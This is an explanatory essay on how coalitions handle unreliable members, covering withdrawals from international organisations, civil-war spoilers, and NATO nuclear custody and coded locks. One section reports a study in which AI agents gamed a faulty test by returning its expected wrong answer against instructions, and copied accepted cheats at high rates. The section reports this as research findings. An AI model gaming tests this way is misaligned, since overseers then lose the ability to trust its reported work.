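
Before a member leaves, nobody can observe how likely it is to misuse the technology outside the coalition, and a calculating cheat has an incentive to exaggerate that risk. The way a member is unreliable gives some guidance on whether to expel it. Expelling an erratic member may end the training and equipment that were reducing its mistakes. An impulsive member may care little about losing its seat, so the decision depends on whether membership physically restrains it, for example through inspectors at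 its plants or a lock that needs a partner's consent to open.

A coalition can also suspend a member's rights while leaving its obligations in place, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did with Syria in 2021. This can stop the member from voting or holding office without freeing it from inspection. But the member may respond by leaving altogether.

### Countries that withdraw or face suspension

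Several African regional organisations suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after coups. The three then left the Economic Community of West African States and formed a rival group, the Alliance of Sahel States. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe this as an effort to save face.

Almost 80% of countries suspended from an organisation later returned, compared with half of those that withdrew, according to a May 2026 article in Good Authority, a political science publication. Its data cover 387 withdrawals and 101 suspensions across 534 organisations between 1914 and 2022, and count the few permanent expulsions as suspensions. Nearly 70% of suspensions followed coups, serious election irregularities or other retreats from democracy and human rights.

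A country's return does not prove that suspension worked. Organisations sometimes readmit countries that have not fully met the conditions, and some governments would have restored elections anyway. Organisations were less likely to suspend countries with large economies, oil or alliances with regional powers. The figures therefore mostly describe members that the others could suspend without much harm to themselves, which may not be true of a state with nuclear weapons. They also leave out treaties without a permanent secretariat, such as the New START agreement on American and Russian nuclear forces.

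How a coalition treats a member it has excluded may affect cooperation after the member returns. In an experiment by Solda and Villeval, cooperation after readmission depended on how long the exclusion lasted and on what players thought the others had intended by punishing them. A suspended government that sees its punishment as a pretext may cooperate less when it returns than one that accepts the reason for it.

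Countries often use the threat of leaving to bargain. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that two-thirds of withdrawals were attempts to negotiate some change, and that governments carry out only about one threat in ten. In 2018, the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, and stayed after securing lower costs. Most organisations require six months to a year's notice, which gives the other members time to negotiate. But a coalition that makes concessions after every threat will receive more of them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recommend regularly reviewing grievances among all members.

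Members are most likely to leave when their preferences have moved away from those of the rest or when their power is declining. A declining state has reason to force a decision now because it expects its bargaining position to get worse, while a rising state can wait.

*Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025) reports that political risk firms are more likely to downgrade countries that leave or face suspension, and that other governments are less likely to sign treaties with them. It also finds that these countries are less likely to win temporary seats on the UN Security Council. These penalties matter most to a government that wants investment and new agreements, and would do little further harm to one already under heavy sanctions.

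An organisation usually survives a member's withdrawal. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) studied 532 organisations from 1909 onward in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* and found that withdrawals did not, on average, make an organisation more likely to close. The departure of founding members did raise the risk. But organisations that economically powerful members had left were more likely to survive, perhaps because they reformed, the member came back, or the remaining members became more united.

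Survival here means only that an organisation still has at least three members and a secretariat, and holds a general meeting at least once every ten years. An arms-control body could meet all these conditions while its most dangerous former member built weapons without restriction.

### How one member's cheating spreads

Keeping a cheat does more harm if other members start to copy it. The expulsion experiment at Brown gave a small sign of this. After the first round, a few of the highest contributors saw that others had given less and kept their places, and they reduced their own contributions slightly. Most later raised them again as the whole group moved towards full contributions.

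*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on copying among AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. The experiments involved 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, or they could cheat by making their code return the wrong answer that the test expected.

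When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents running the same model into teams that could see their members' earlier work and whether it had been accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. But agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which they could see an accepted cheat.

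Rejecting a cheat did little to stop agents who saw it from cheating too. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always with a rejection beside it, 59 cheated. In another experiment, Vaid added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, and copying fell from 96% to 68%.

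Warnings from honest agents helped more if the cheat had not already been accepted. After a teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record contained no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% when the cheat had already been accepted.

Vaid suggests that agents treated acceptance as permission, but also that the cheat showed them how to pass a test that honest code could not. The second explanation helps explain why agents copied the cheat even after a rejection. It also limits the comparison with arms control, because a government that learns of a neighbour's secret weapons programme does not gain the means to build one, though it may learn how to hide one.

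The agents also had much less to lose than a government or a company. Rejection had no lasting consequences for them, so the experiments cannot show how well a serious penalty would deter copying. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the gap shrank to 39% against 32% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

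Vaid connects the results to research on people, who follow a rule less often when they see others break it with approval. That research makes an effect in the same direction plausible for officials or employees, but gives no reason to expect anything near 94%. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that one country's withdrawal does not normally lead others to withdraw. Because withdrawal is public and usually lawful, their finding is weak evidence about whether governments copy one another's secret violations.

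## Civil-war peace agreements and the parties that wreck them

A party that abandons a peace agreement after a civil war, or never signs it, usually still has an army. The others risk a return to war, which can be far worse than before. In Rwanda, about 10,000 people died in the civil war before the 1993 peace agreement, and more than 800,000 died in the genocide that followed the agreement's collapse a year later. The International Peace Institute lists five countries where broken agreements led to worse violence, including Angola, where it happened twice.

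The theory of spoilers comes from civil-war peace processes. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman, 1997) defines spoilers as leaders and parties who believe a peace threatens their power, world view or interests and who use violence against it. A spoiler must have a peace to wreck, so the term applies only after at least two warring parties have publicly committed themselves to peace.

Stedman's 2000 revision compares five attempts in the 1990s to manage spoilers. He concludes that the outcome depends largely on the custodian, the outside body or power that oversees the agreement. In all five cases, the custodian was mainly the United Nations.

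### What a spoiler wants, and who is behind it

An inside spoiler has signed the agreement but works against it. It has to comply enough to look sincere while keeping enough of its army to attack later, so it hides its violations. An outside spoiler has not signed, so it has no such reason for restraint. It may assassinate moderates, or carry out massacres whenever the talks make progress.

There may be more than one spoiler, and a measure that weakens one can strengthen another. Custodians also need to know whether a party's leader or its followers are behind the obstruction. If it is the leader, replacing him may change the party's behaviour. Stedman notes that a settlement in Zimbabwe became possible only after Abel Muzorewa replaced Ian Smith as head of the government. If it is the followers, a leader who wants peace may stall for fear that they will turn on him.

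Stedman puts most weight on the spoiler's aims, and distinguishes three types.

- **Limited spoilers** want something specific, such as physical security, recognition or a share of power. They may fight hard for it.
- **Greedy spoilers** want more when taking it is cheap and less when it is costly.
- **Total spoilers** want all the power and will not change their minds. They sign agreements only to gain an advantage.

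The greedy spoiler resembles the calculating cheat described earlier. A total spoiler differs from both the cheat and the impulsive member because it may be very patient. The earlier threshold for the discount factor, (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, assumes that a member values joint compliance at 3. If a total spoiler values compliance at only 1, the same as open conflict, the threshold becomes (5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 1, which no member that discounts the future at all can meet.

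A limited spoiler with an unmet demand might value compliance at 1.5, which gives a threshold of 0.875. Meeting the demand could raise that value to 3 and lower the threshold back to 0.5.

### Three strategies for custodians

Inducement means giving the spoiler what it asks for, which may be protection, a larger share of the benefits or recognition of its cause. Stedman found that custodians often used it by default, without asking whether it suited the spoiler.

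Socialisation means setting rules of acceptable conduct and rewarding or punishing the spoiler according to how well it keeps them. The custodian also tries to persuade the spoiler's leaders, and the public, that the rules are worth keeping.

Coercion includes threats and the use of force, but custodians in the 1990s more often used two other forms. In the "departing-train" strategy, the custodian rejects the spoiler's demands as illegitimate and continues the peace process without it, usually towards a fixed date such as an election. The spoiler can still join before that date. In the withdrawal strategy, the custodian threatens to remove its peacekeepers and support unless the parties comply.

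Stedman matches the strategies to the types as follows.

| Type of spoiler | Recommended strategy | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Inducement, if the other parties can accept the demand | Threats may provoke more violence |
| Greedy | Long-term socialisation, with some coercion if needed | Concessions alone encourage new demands |
| Total | Force, or going ahead without it | Concessions strengthen it, and withdrawal gives it what it wants |

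### Angola: concessions after a lost election

In May 1991, the Angolan government and the rebel movement UNITA agreed to merge their armies and hold elections. Both sides had rejected power-sharing because they expected to win, so the loser would get nothing, not even a minor ministry or a provincial governorship. For the loser, the election would be much like the known last round of a repeated game, because there would be no later reward for having cooperated.

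Both sides also kept their armies. By May 1992, about 70% of an estimated 160,000 soldiers had reported to assembly points, but only 6,000 had left military service. UNITA's forces stayed disciplined, while the government's suffered from desertion and drunkenness.

The United States had warning that UNITA might try to seize the country by force. A senior aide to UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, defected and described a plan to do so. In August 1992, Savimbi told officials in Washington that his generals thought a surprise attack would succeed. But until late that summer, American and UN officials worried more about whether the government would accept defeat.

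President Eduardo dos Santos won about 49.5% of the vote in September and Savimbi won 40%, so the election required a second round. International observers judged the election free of fraud. Savimbi claimed the government had stolen it, withdrew his generals from the joint army and attacked across the country.

South Africa's foreign minister proposed a government of national unity instead of new elections, and the United States pressed the election's winners to share power. American diplomats in Angola wanted an ultimatum backed by military force, but officials in Washington believed Savimbi only wanted a better deal. Some of those officials had worked with him for years, when the United States was arming UNITA. By the time Savimbi returned to serious talks in November 1993, 300,000 Angolans had died. He returned after the government had rearmed and won back territory and the UN had imposed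 sanctions.

Stedman classifies UNITA as a greedy spoiler and argues that concessions encouraged it. The sequence of events supports him, but nobody can know whether an ultimatum would have stopped Savimbi in October 1992, when he was confident of winning the war.

### Mozambique: concessions with a limit

RENAMO, a rebel movement that South Africa had trained, signed a peace agreement with the government of Mozambique in October 1992. RENAMO had killed civilians indiscriminately and forced children to fight, and many observers doubted that it would honor the agreement. UN peacekeepers arrived late, which gave both sides an excuse to stall. RENAMO then boycotted the peace process for three months.

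The UN's representative, Aldo Ajello, learned from the mediators that RENAMO's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, badly wanted to be recognised as a national politician rather than a South African puppet. Presidents of neighbouring countries began to receive him as one. Ajello also had $15 million from Italy to turn RENAMO into a political party, and could release it in stages as RENAMO met its obligations. The sum was less than 2% of the $800 million the UN spent on the peace process, but it gave Ajello a great deal of influence because RENAMO had no diamonds or timber to sell.

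The concessions also encouraged Dhlakama to keep asking for more. In October 1993, Ajello used a visit by the UN Secretary-General to warn that the UN might leave, and RENAMO renewed its promises. The threat became less believable as the election approached, because nobody expected the UN to spend so much and then leave without holding the vote.

RENAMO tried to boycott the October 1994 election and reject the results. South Africa and Zimbabwe warned Dhlakama that they would not accept obstruction, while the UN and the United States promised to investigate any fraud. He gave way, and RENAMO took its seats in parliament. Each side had kept only a few thousand soldiers in reserve, too few to win the war quickly.

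Stedman calls this successful management of a limited spoiler. The success lasted nearly two decades, until RENAMO returned to armed conflict in 2013 with Dhlakama still its leader. Alex Vines covers that return in a chapter of *Warlord Democrats in Africa*.

### Cambodia: going ahead without the Khmer Rouge

The Khmer Rouge had caused the deaths of nearly 2 million Cambodians while in power. It signed the Paris peace agreement of October 1991 along with three other factions, including the State of Cambodia, the government in the capital. For several months it cooperated in some ways while breaking the ceasefire and keeping UN staff out of its territory. Some experts thought it had a moderate wing that wanted peace. In June 1992, the Khmer Rouge refused to disarm.

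The deputy commander of the UN force favoured a show of strength. His superiors, Yasushi Akashi and General John Sanderson, feared that the countries supplying the troops would not fight a war and that the governments backing the agreement would disagree over using force. Akashi instead examined the Khmer Rouge's demands. One amounted to expelling ethnic Vietnamese civilians, and another would have dismantled the country's administration, which the UN could not replace. He concluded that the Khmer Rouge wanted to gain through the agreement what it had failed to win in battle or negotiation.

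The UN therefore went ahead with the election without the Khmer Rouge. Sanderson moved his troops to protect the voting and enlisted soldiers from the other factions to help. China and Thailand, which had supported the Khmer Rouge, backed the election. The UN also started a radio station to assure voters that their ballots would be secret. The Khmer Rouge increased its attacks in March and April 1993 but launched no major offensive against the vote in May. The group split in 1996, and a year later its own soldiers overthrew Pol Pot, its leader.

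Going ahead without the Khmer Rouge made the UN more dependent on the State of Cambodia. That faction's police were attacking and killing members of rival parties, but Akashi did little about it because there could be no election if the faction left too. When the faction lost the vote, its officials organised riots and threatened that one region would secede. The UN accepted a coalition that gave the faction more power than it had won. In July 1997, the faction drove out its partners by force.

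In the previous section's expulsion model, removing one member similarly changes what the rest can do to one another. Stedman counts the State of Cambodia as a second spoiler, of the greedy type, that the custodians had failed to recognise.

### Rwanda: a threat that reached the wrong party

In August 1993, President Juvénal Habyarimana of Rwanda made peace with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up mostly of exiles from the Tutsi minority. They agreed to share power and merge their armies. The agreement excluded the CDR, an extremist party of the Hutu majority, because the RPF considered the party's belief in ethnic superiority incompatible with a settlement. France and the United States had wanted to include it. The signatories hoped that a strong UN force would contain the CDR, but the force that arrived was smaller than agreed.

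Habyarimana delayed forming the new government. Some observers thought he was helping the extremists prepare for war, while others thought he feared for his life. American officials saw no split between him and the extremists, and assumed the extremists would follow his lead.

On 11 January 1994, the UN force commander, Roméo Dallaire, sent his headquarters a warning from a defector. Militias were training to carry out a genocide and had lists of moderate Hutu politicians to kill. They also planned to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that the UN would leave. Headquarters did not let Dallaire search for weapons without the local authorities, some of whom were involved in the plot.

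The UN instead threatened to withdraw unless the parties carried out the agreement. On 6 April, the day after the Security Council repeated the warning, Habyarimana promised to install the new government. Assassins killed him as he returned to the capital that night. His Presidential Guard and the CDR murdered most moderate Hutu leaders, and militias began killing Tutsi throughout the country. The Guard also killed ten Belgian peacekeepers. The UN then reduced its force.

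In Stedman's analysis, Habyarimana was a limited spoiler who gave in to pressure, while the CDR was a total spoiler that wanted the UN gone. The UN's threat to leave punished the parties that supported the agreement and encouraged the one trying to destroy it. The threat cannot have been the main cause of the genocide, since planning was under way by January, but it showed the extremists that the UN was looking for a way to leave.

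### Character or opportunity?

Stedman's advice depends on diagnosing a spoiler correctly, and he admits that treating leaders' traits as permanent raises questions about how much their circumstances matter. Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major make this their main objection in *The Perils of Profiling* (2007), arguing that power and opportunity, rather than fixed character, determine who becomes a spoiler.

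The same cases can be read this way. UNITA returned to war when its army was intact, diamonds paid for its weapons and the government's army was falling apart. It came back to the talks once the government had recovered. RENAMO had little money, few troops and a patron that wanted a settlement. China had stopped helping the Khmer Rouge. In Rwanda, the extremists had armed militias and faced a weak UN force that was threatening to leave.

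Power therefore explains three of the cases at least as well as character does. Rwanda is harder to explain this way. The extremists there lost the whole country to the RPF within a few months, so they either badly misjudged their strength or cared about something other than keeping power. Habyarimana and the CDR also responded in opposite ways to the same threat, which is hard to explain without considering what each wanted or feared.

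Tufts University's *Angola* records that UNITA kept fighting until Savimbi died in 2002, which seems to support Stedman. But government troops killed him in a war that UNITA was losing, so the movement's leadership and its prospects changed at the same time. Dhlakama's return to fighting is evidence against the idea that types are fixed, unless Stedman was wrong to think Dhlakama's aims were limited.

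Other states can also create opportunities for spoilers. *State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements* argues that governments that intervene in a civil war keep influencing their ally after it signs a peace agreement. This fits Cambodia and Mozambique, where the spoilers' former patrons wanted the agreements to work.

A custodian usually has to act before it can be sure of a spoiler's type. In Angola and Rwanda, defectors described the plans weeks or months in advance, but officials had reasons not to believe them. Accepting the warnings would have meant turning against a former ally in Angola and taking costly military action in Rwanda. In Mozambique, RENAMO's brutality suggested that it was a total spoiler, which by Stedman's account it was not. The type can be unclear even in hindsight. Stedman describes Savimbi as seeing the conflict in all-or-nothing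 terms, which fits a total spoiler better than a greedy one.

Custodians can test what a party says it wants. If it claims to be afraid, they can offer protection and see whether it then disarms. Akashi similarly examined the Khmer Rouge's demands and found that meeting them would destroy the agreement. The test is risky if the party can use the concession in a new war.

A safer approach is to choose measures that would help with any type of spoiler. Disbanding most of both armies before an election would have limited the damage in Angola whether Savimbi was a greedy spoiler, a total spoiler or just frightened. Soldiers and revenue are also easier to measure than intentions. But a party that fears betrayal will resist disarming as firmly as one planning an attack.

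### How violence turns the other side against the moderates

Extremists can also wreck an agreement without defeating anybody, by making one side doubt the other's moderates. *Sabotaging the Peace* (Kydd and Walter, 2002) models how a small group does this when a government is negotiating with moderate opponents who have violent extremists on their own side.

1. The government does not know whether the moderates are sincere about peace.
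2. The extremists decide whether to attack.
3. Sincere moderates try to stop them but may fail. Insincere moderates let them go ahead.
4. The government sees whether an attack happens, but not how hard the moderates tried to prevent it. It then decides whether it still trusts them enough to continue.

The effect of an attack depends on how strong the government thinks the moderates are. If they look strong, an attack suggests that they chose not to prevent it, but if they look weak, the government expected some attacks anyway and learns little from one.

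An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. The government starts out 70% confident that the moderates are sincere. If they are insincere, an attack succeeds 90% of the time. If they are sincere, an attack succeeds 20% of the time when they are strong and 80% of the time when they are weak.

| How the moderates look | Confidence before | After an attack | After no attack |
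|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 70% | 34% | 95% |
| Weak | 70% | 67% | 82% |

For strong moderates, the figure after an attack is (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.34. If the government needs to be at least 50% confident to continue, one attack ends talks with strong moderates, while it would take eight attacks in a row to end talks with weak ones.

Kydd and Walter apply the model to attacks on Israel by the Palestinian group Hamas. Bombings in late 1993, soon after the first Oslo agreement, did not stop the peace process. Few Israelis thought the Palestinian leader, Yasser Arafat, could prevent all such attacks, and in 1994 only 35% believed his organisation could control terrorism. In January 1996, Arafat won 88% of the vote in the first Palestinian election and looked much stronger. Hamas began a new series of bombings the next month. Israeli support for the peace process fell sharply,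 and the government that had negotiated it lost the election in May.

The timing fits the model, but the 1996 attacks killed far more people than those of 1993. Voters may have turned against the government because of the deaths, whatever they thought of Arafat, and evidence from one conflict is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Attacks in 1998 failed to prevent another agreement, at Wye. By then, Arafat had done more against Hamas. The agreement also required the Palestinians to take security measures before Israel gave up territory, and the US Central Intelligence Agency was to check that they did. Israel could therefore learn how hard Arafat was trying to stop the attacks, instead of having to infer this from the number of attacks.

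Kydd and Walter's *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006) describes spoiling as an attempt to make moderates look both weak and untrustworthy. Looking weak protects moderates from blame for an attack, but a government gains less from an agreement with a partner that cannot control its own side.

### Who decides that a party is a spoiler?

Governments can label anybody who objects to their terms a "spoiler". Newman and Richmond (2006), in *Peace Building and Spoilers*, point out that a party may reasonably object to a peace that is unfair or imposed by outsiders, and may want to improve the agreement rather than destroy it. They also argue that mediators can encourage spoiling by offering concessions to keep their own efforts from failing.

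Stedman's cases give some support to both points. The Khmer Rouge complained that the UN had not taken control of the State of Cambodia's administration, and the complaint was partly justified. France's military saw the RPF as the party that would accept no compromise, and it stayed on friendly terms with the forces that later committed the genocide.

Stedman's definition of a spoiler requires violence, which prevents some misuse of the label by excluding parties that only argue or refuse to sign. But custodians still have to judge which demands are legitimate, and they often have interests of their own. Newman and Richmond's criticism is a good reason to examine a party's complaint separately from its conduct. In Cambodia, for example, the UN could have taken firmer control of the administration without rewarding the Khmer Rouge for refusing to disarm.

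### Evidence from larger numbers of agreements

Stedman chose five cases and judged success by whether the spoiler ended up weaker or stronger than its opponents. Later researchers have used larger samples. Reiter (2016) built a global dataset of violence by spoilers after peace agreements and describes this violence as serious but predictable and manageable.

*Liberal Peace Implementation and the Durability of Post-war Peace* examines 34 comprehensive agreements signed since the end of the Cold War. Peace lasted longer where the parties carried out the agreement's liberal provisions, and UN peacekeepers also helped. These findings support Stedman's view that custodians matter, but the paper does not test his typology. The parties that carried out their promises may also have been the ones that already wanted peace most.

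### What carries over to weapons and technology

Some of Stedman's findings about spoilers also apply to members that break an arms agreement or an export rule, although most of these members don't use violence against their partners and so don't meet his definition.

The lesson about withdrawal applies most directly. A government that threatens to abandon a treaty because one member is cheating also threatens the members that comply. If the cheating member wants the treaty's limits to disappear, withdrawal would give it what it wants.

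Ajello's fund, which paid RENAMO in stages, is another useful model. It worked because RENAMO needed the money and had few other sources. The same approach could persuade a poor state to destroy its weapons, but it would have little effect on a state that earns more by selling them.

The model of extremist violence also applies to breaches by people a government is supposed to control. If a company illegally exports weapons equipment from a state with strict controls, other members may suspect that the state allowed it, whereas the same sale from a badly run state looks more like a mistake. Inspectors can reduce this doubt by checking what the government does to enforce the rules, as the Wye agreement provided.

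Going ahead without the spoiler is much harder to apply to dangerous technologies. The Khmer Rouge lost influence once the other factions had an elected government and foreign support, but a state with nuclear weapons does not become less dangerous when the others meet without it. Force is also riskier against such a state than against a guerrilla army.

Arms agreements also rarely have a custodian with its own troops in the country, so the members usually have to act as custodians themselves, even though some may be allies of the violator or be cheating too. Leadership matters in both settings, and the fall of Syria's government in 2024 is a test of whether a new leader changes a state's conduct over chemical weapons. A new leader in a civil war can send the soldiers home, but a new government that inherits a secret weapons programme may not know where all of it is.

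## Nuclear weapons in unreliable hands: allies, coups and leaders

The United States began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons in Europe in the 1960s, after American inspectors found that allied soldiers could probably have used the weapons without permission. A pilot without the code cannot arm a bomb, whatever he intends, so the locks make it less important to judge intentions correctly. The custodians of civil-war peace agreements, by contrast, had to guess what a party's leader wanted, and they sometimes guessed wrong.

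### American warheads on allied missiles

In the late 1950s the United States supplied NATO allies with aircraft and missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and trained their crews. It kept formal custody of the warheads, as American law required. But according to a National Security Archive history of the deployments in Turkey (2019), it was sometimes unclear who actually controlled the warheads.

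In late 1960, five members of Congress visited more than fifteen nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Their chairman, Chet Holifield, called the custody system "fictional" in his February 1961 report to President Kennedy on behalf of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961).

The best-known story from the trip comes from the physicist Harold Agnew, who travelled with the group and recalled it in a government film many years later (Burr 2014, *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*). At one air base, Agnew saw West German fighter-bombers carrying American nuclear bombs. He asked the young American sentry what he would do if the pilots ran out to take off without permission. The sentry did not know, so Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs.

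Firmer evidence comes from *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), a secret report that an American official wrote after touring allied bases in April 1962. According to the report, allied forces could easily take the weapons already mounted on aircraft and missiles, and the United States had no effective plan to stop them. The American custodians at air force sites carried pistols only to defend themselves and relied on allied troops to deal with intruders.

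According to the report, each Jupiter launch site had three missiles that could reach the Soviet Union and were ready to fire within fifteen minutes. An American officer in the launch van wore the keys that allowed the crew to fuel and prepare them. A separate firing key stayed in a safe until an authenticated order arrived from NATO headquarters. But anyone who removed the officer could eventually have reached the wiring and launched a missile. The Americans could not reach the warheads unless the allied crew lowered the missiles, so the report calls American custody of the warheads "essentially symbolic".

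Holifield's group worried about coups and sabotage in unstable countries, and the concern in the 1962 report was a commander who would use everything he had if his troops were losing. Washington feared these more than an allied government calmly deciding to start a war. Threats of later punishment do little to restrain coup plotters, saboteurs or a commander who is losing. Expelling the allies would not have helped either, because NATO wanted their forces ready to use the weapons.

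### Locks that need a code

The Jupiter missiles had a dual-key arrangement, in which each country held something required for launch. Its weakness was that the American key controlled the launching equipment, and the allied crew lived beside it. Agnew proposed an electronic lock instead, with the master control in American hands. At a hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), Holifield recalled that the aim was to guard against seizure of the weapons, or a "Colonel's Revolt".

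The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains Kennedy's order of 6 June 1962 to buy such devices for all the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. It also contains the advice he followed, from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. Stop one deranged individual.
2. Meet the legal and political requirement for American control.
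3. Prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority during a crisis or a battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or government that had seized it by force.

Existing safeguards already partly achieved the first aim. The last could not be achieved until engineers could build a weapon that destroyed itself when somebody tampered with it. Wiesner expected the available locks to protect well against individuals and to deter troops from unauthorised use.

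Bombs and longer-range missiles were to get an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon from working until someone entered a preset number. On some older bombs, a combination lock would cover the socket for an arming plug. Any level of command could hold the numbers, and in an emergency headquarters could release them to the American custodian at the site. Engineers later called these devices permissive action links, or PALs. They separate possession of a weapon from the ability to use it, while guards and launch keys cannot do this once the wrong people control the site. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) quotes a weapons designer who compared the difficulty of bypassing a PAL to that of removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end.

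Kennedy's order to put locks on nuclear weapons covered American forces in NATO as well as allied ones. Holifield's committee objected because it had wanted locks only where foreigners might seize a weapon, and saw no need for them on American ships. Holifield complained that some of the president's advisers cared too much about treating all allies alike. But an ally can more easily accept locks on everyone's weapons than locks that single it out as untrustworthy, and American troops could also include a deranged individual.

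The programme was to cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964, but Kennedy did not wait for it. A month before his order, officials told Congress in the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) that he had decided to resume sending weapons to allied forces. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the locks top priority.

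### Coups and quarrels between allies

Turkey had a military coup in May 1960, a little over a year after the first American bombs arrived there. The congressional committee's staff later told the State Department that NATO's commander, General Lauris Norstad, had twice almost ordered all the weapons out. Norstad denied it. He said that officers had only checked that the routine evacuation plans were up to date, and that he had not known of the check at the time. Both accounts appear in documents from the period.

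France faced a more direct threat when generals opposed to Algerian independence seized Algiers on the night of 21 April 1961. At the time, a French team in the Sahara was preparing a nuclear test for about 1 May. The government ordered the team to explode the device as soon as possible, and it did so at dawn on 25 April, a few hours after the revolt had collapsed.

Many later accounts describe a race to keep the bomb from the rebels. In Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012), Jeffrey Lewis traces this version to a two-page article of 1968 that relied largely on one unnamed participant. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais later examined more sources, interviewed former officials, and found that President de Gaulle also wanted to show France and the world that he was still in charge. The desert heat gave the scientists another reason to hurry, because it was making their instruments unreliable.

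It is less clear whether the rebels wanted the bomb. Lewis, summarising a draft by Tertrais, writes that they seemed uninterested in it or unaware of its value. But the physicist Yves Rocard recalled that the rebel leader, Maurice Challe, had asked the general in charge of the test to keep the bomb for him. Some officers at the site also doubted the loyalty of the troops around them. RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) says only that the generals could conceivably have ended up with a nuclear device. Whatever the main motive for the test, it left no bomb at the site for the rebels to capture.

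In July 1974, Greece's military government backed a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island. This brought two NATO members that hosted American nuclear weapons close to war with each other. The US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, told the British foreign secretary by telephone that the weapons in both countries "had been secured". Later accounts describe American crews moving bombs from ready-to-fly aircraft into storage. Kissinger's remark is contemporary evidence that Washington took some precaution, but it does not show what the crews did.

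By August 1975, Congress had cut off military aid to Turkey, which had closed most American installations in response. On 9 August, officials at the White House discussed the nuclear bombs at Incirlik, an air base in southern Turkey, according to notes published by the National Security Archive. The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, suggested telling the Turkish government that there had been some mistake and then removing the weapons. General George Brown, the most senior US officer, said that a couple of Turks had wandered into "these areas", apparently the storage sites. If the American officer in charge could not reach his superiors, he was free to start shooting. Brown wanted to allow this only in an obvious raid. He added that the Turks had behaved responsibly, and their government made no move against the weapons.

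In July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Erdoğan. Tanker aircraft from Incirlik air base refuelled fighters that the plotters were flying. The authorities arrested the base's Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, and cut off its outside electricity for about a week. Analysts believed that about 50 American nuclear bombs were stored there, and the National Security Archive gave the same figure in 2019.

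There is no public evidence that Van or anybody else tried to reach the bombs. They were in underground vaults with American guards and coded locks, so the commander's arrest was much less dangerous than a coup at a Jupiter base would have been in 1961. But locks mainly delay a government that seizes a bomb. If it held the bomb for months, it could take it apart for its nuclear material, and the United States would have to recover it before then.

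American bombs remain in Europe, and the number of allies that train to carry them is growing. In June 2025, Britain announced it would buy twelve F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear mission. British pilots would depend on the United States to release the bombs, although Britain also has its own nuclear missiles on submarines.

### "Always" and "never"

Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give the order and never to work otherwise, but steps towards one goal often make the other harder to reach. For example, a lock that prevents unauthorised use can also stop someone with permission from using the weapon. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992).

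General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to take over as NATO's commander, put the military's case at the 1962 hearing. He accepted that locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon. But he warned that communications would be poor in a nuclear war, and that if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, American troops could find that their own weapons did not work, leaving NATO "disarmed in effect". His worry was reasonable, since Holifield's group had found one base that relied on ordinary commercial telephone lines.

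The armed forces accepted locks more slowly for weapons that stayed in American hands. Officials postponed a decision in August 1963 on locks for the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, told Burr that the missiles had no locking codes until 1977. He thinks the command system favoured "always" far more than "never" for much of the Cold War. Blair (2014) makes a similar argument about accidents in a review of a book by the journalist Eric Schlosser.

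Blair also wrote that the Minuteman's secret launch code was eight zeros, a popular claim. Bellovin (2004) objects in *The secret code is 00000000* that Blair confused permissive action links with other systems for controlling use. A weak launch code on an American missile would therefore not show that the locks on bombs in Europe were equally weak.

### How many keys?

A coalition that shares control of a weapon can choose between "always" and "never" by setting how many keys the weapon needs. Requiring only one key is more dangerous than it looks, even if everybody means well. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take an action alone, it happens if any one of them thinks it would do more good than harm. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic person's estimate, which is likely to be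 too high.

Suppose an action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and five people estimate that value with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the action is worthwhile. The chance that at least one of them does so is 58%. If three of the five had to agree before anyone could act, the chance of wrongly going ahead would be about 3%.

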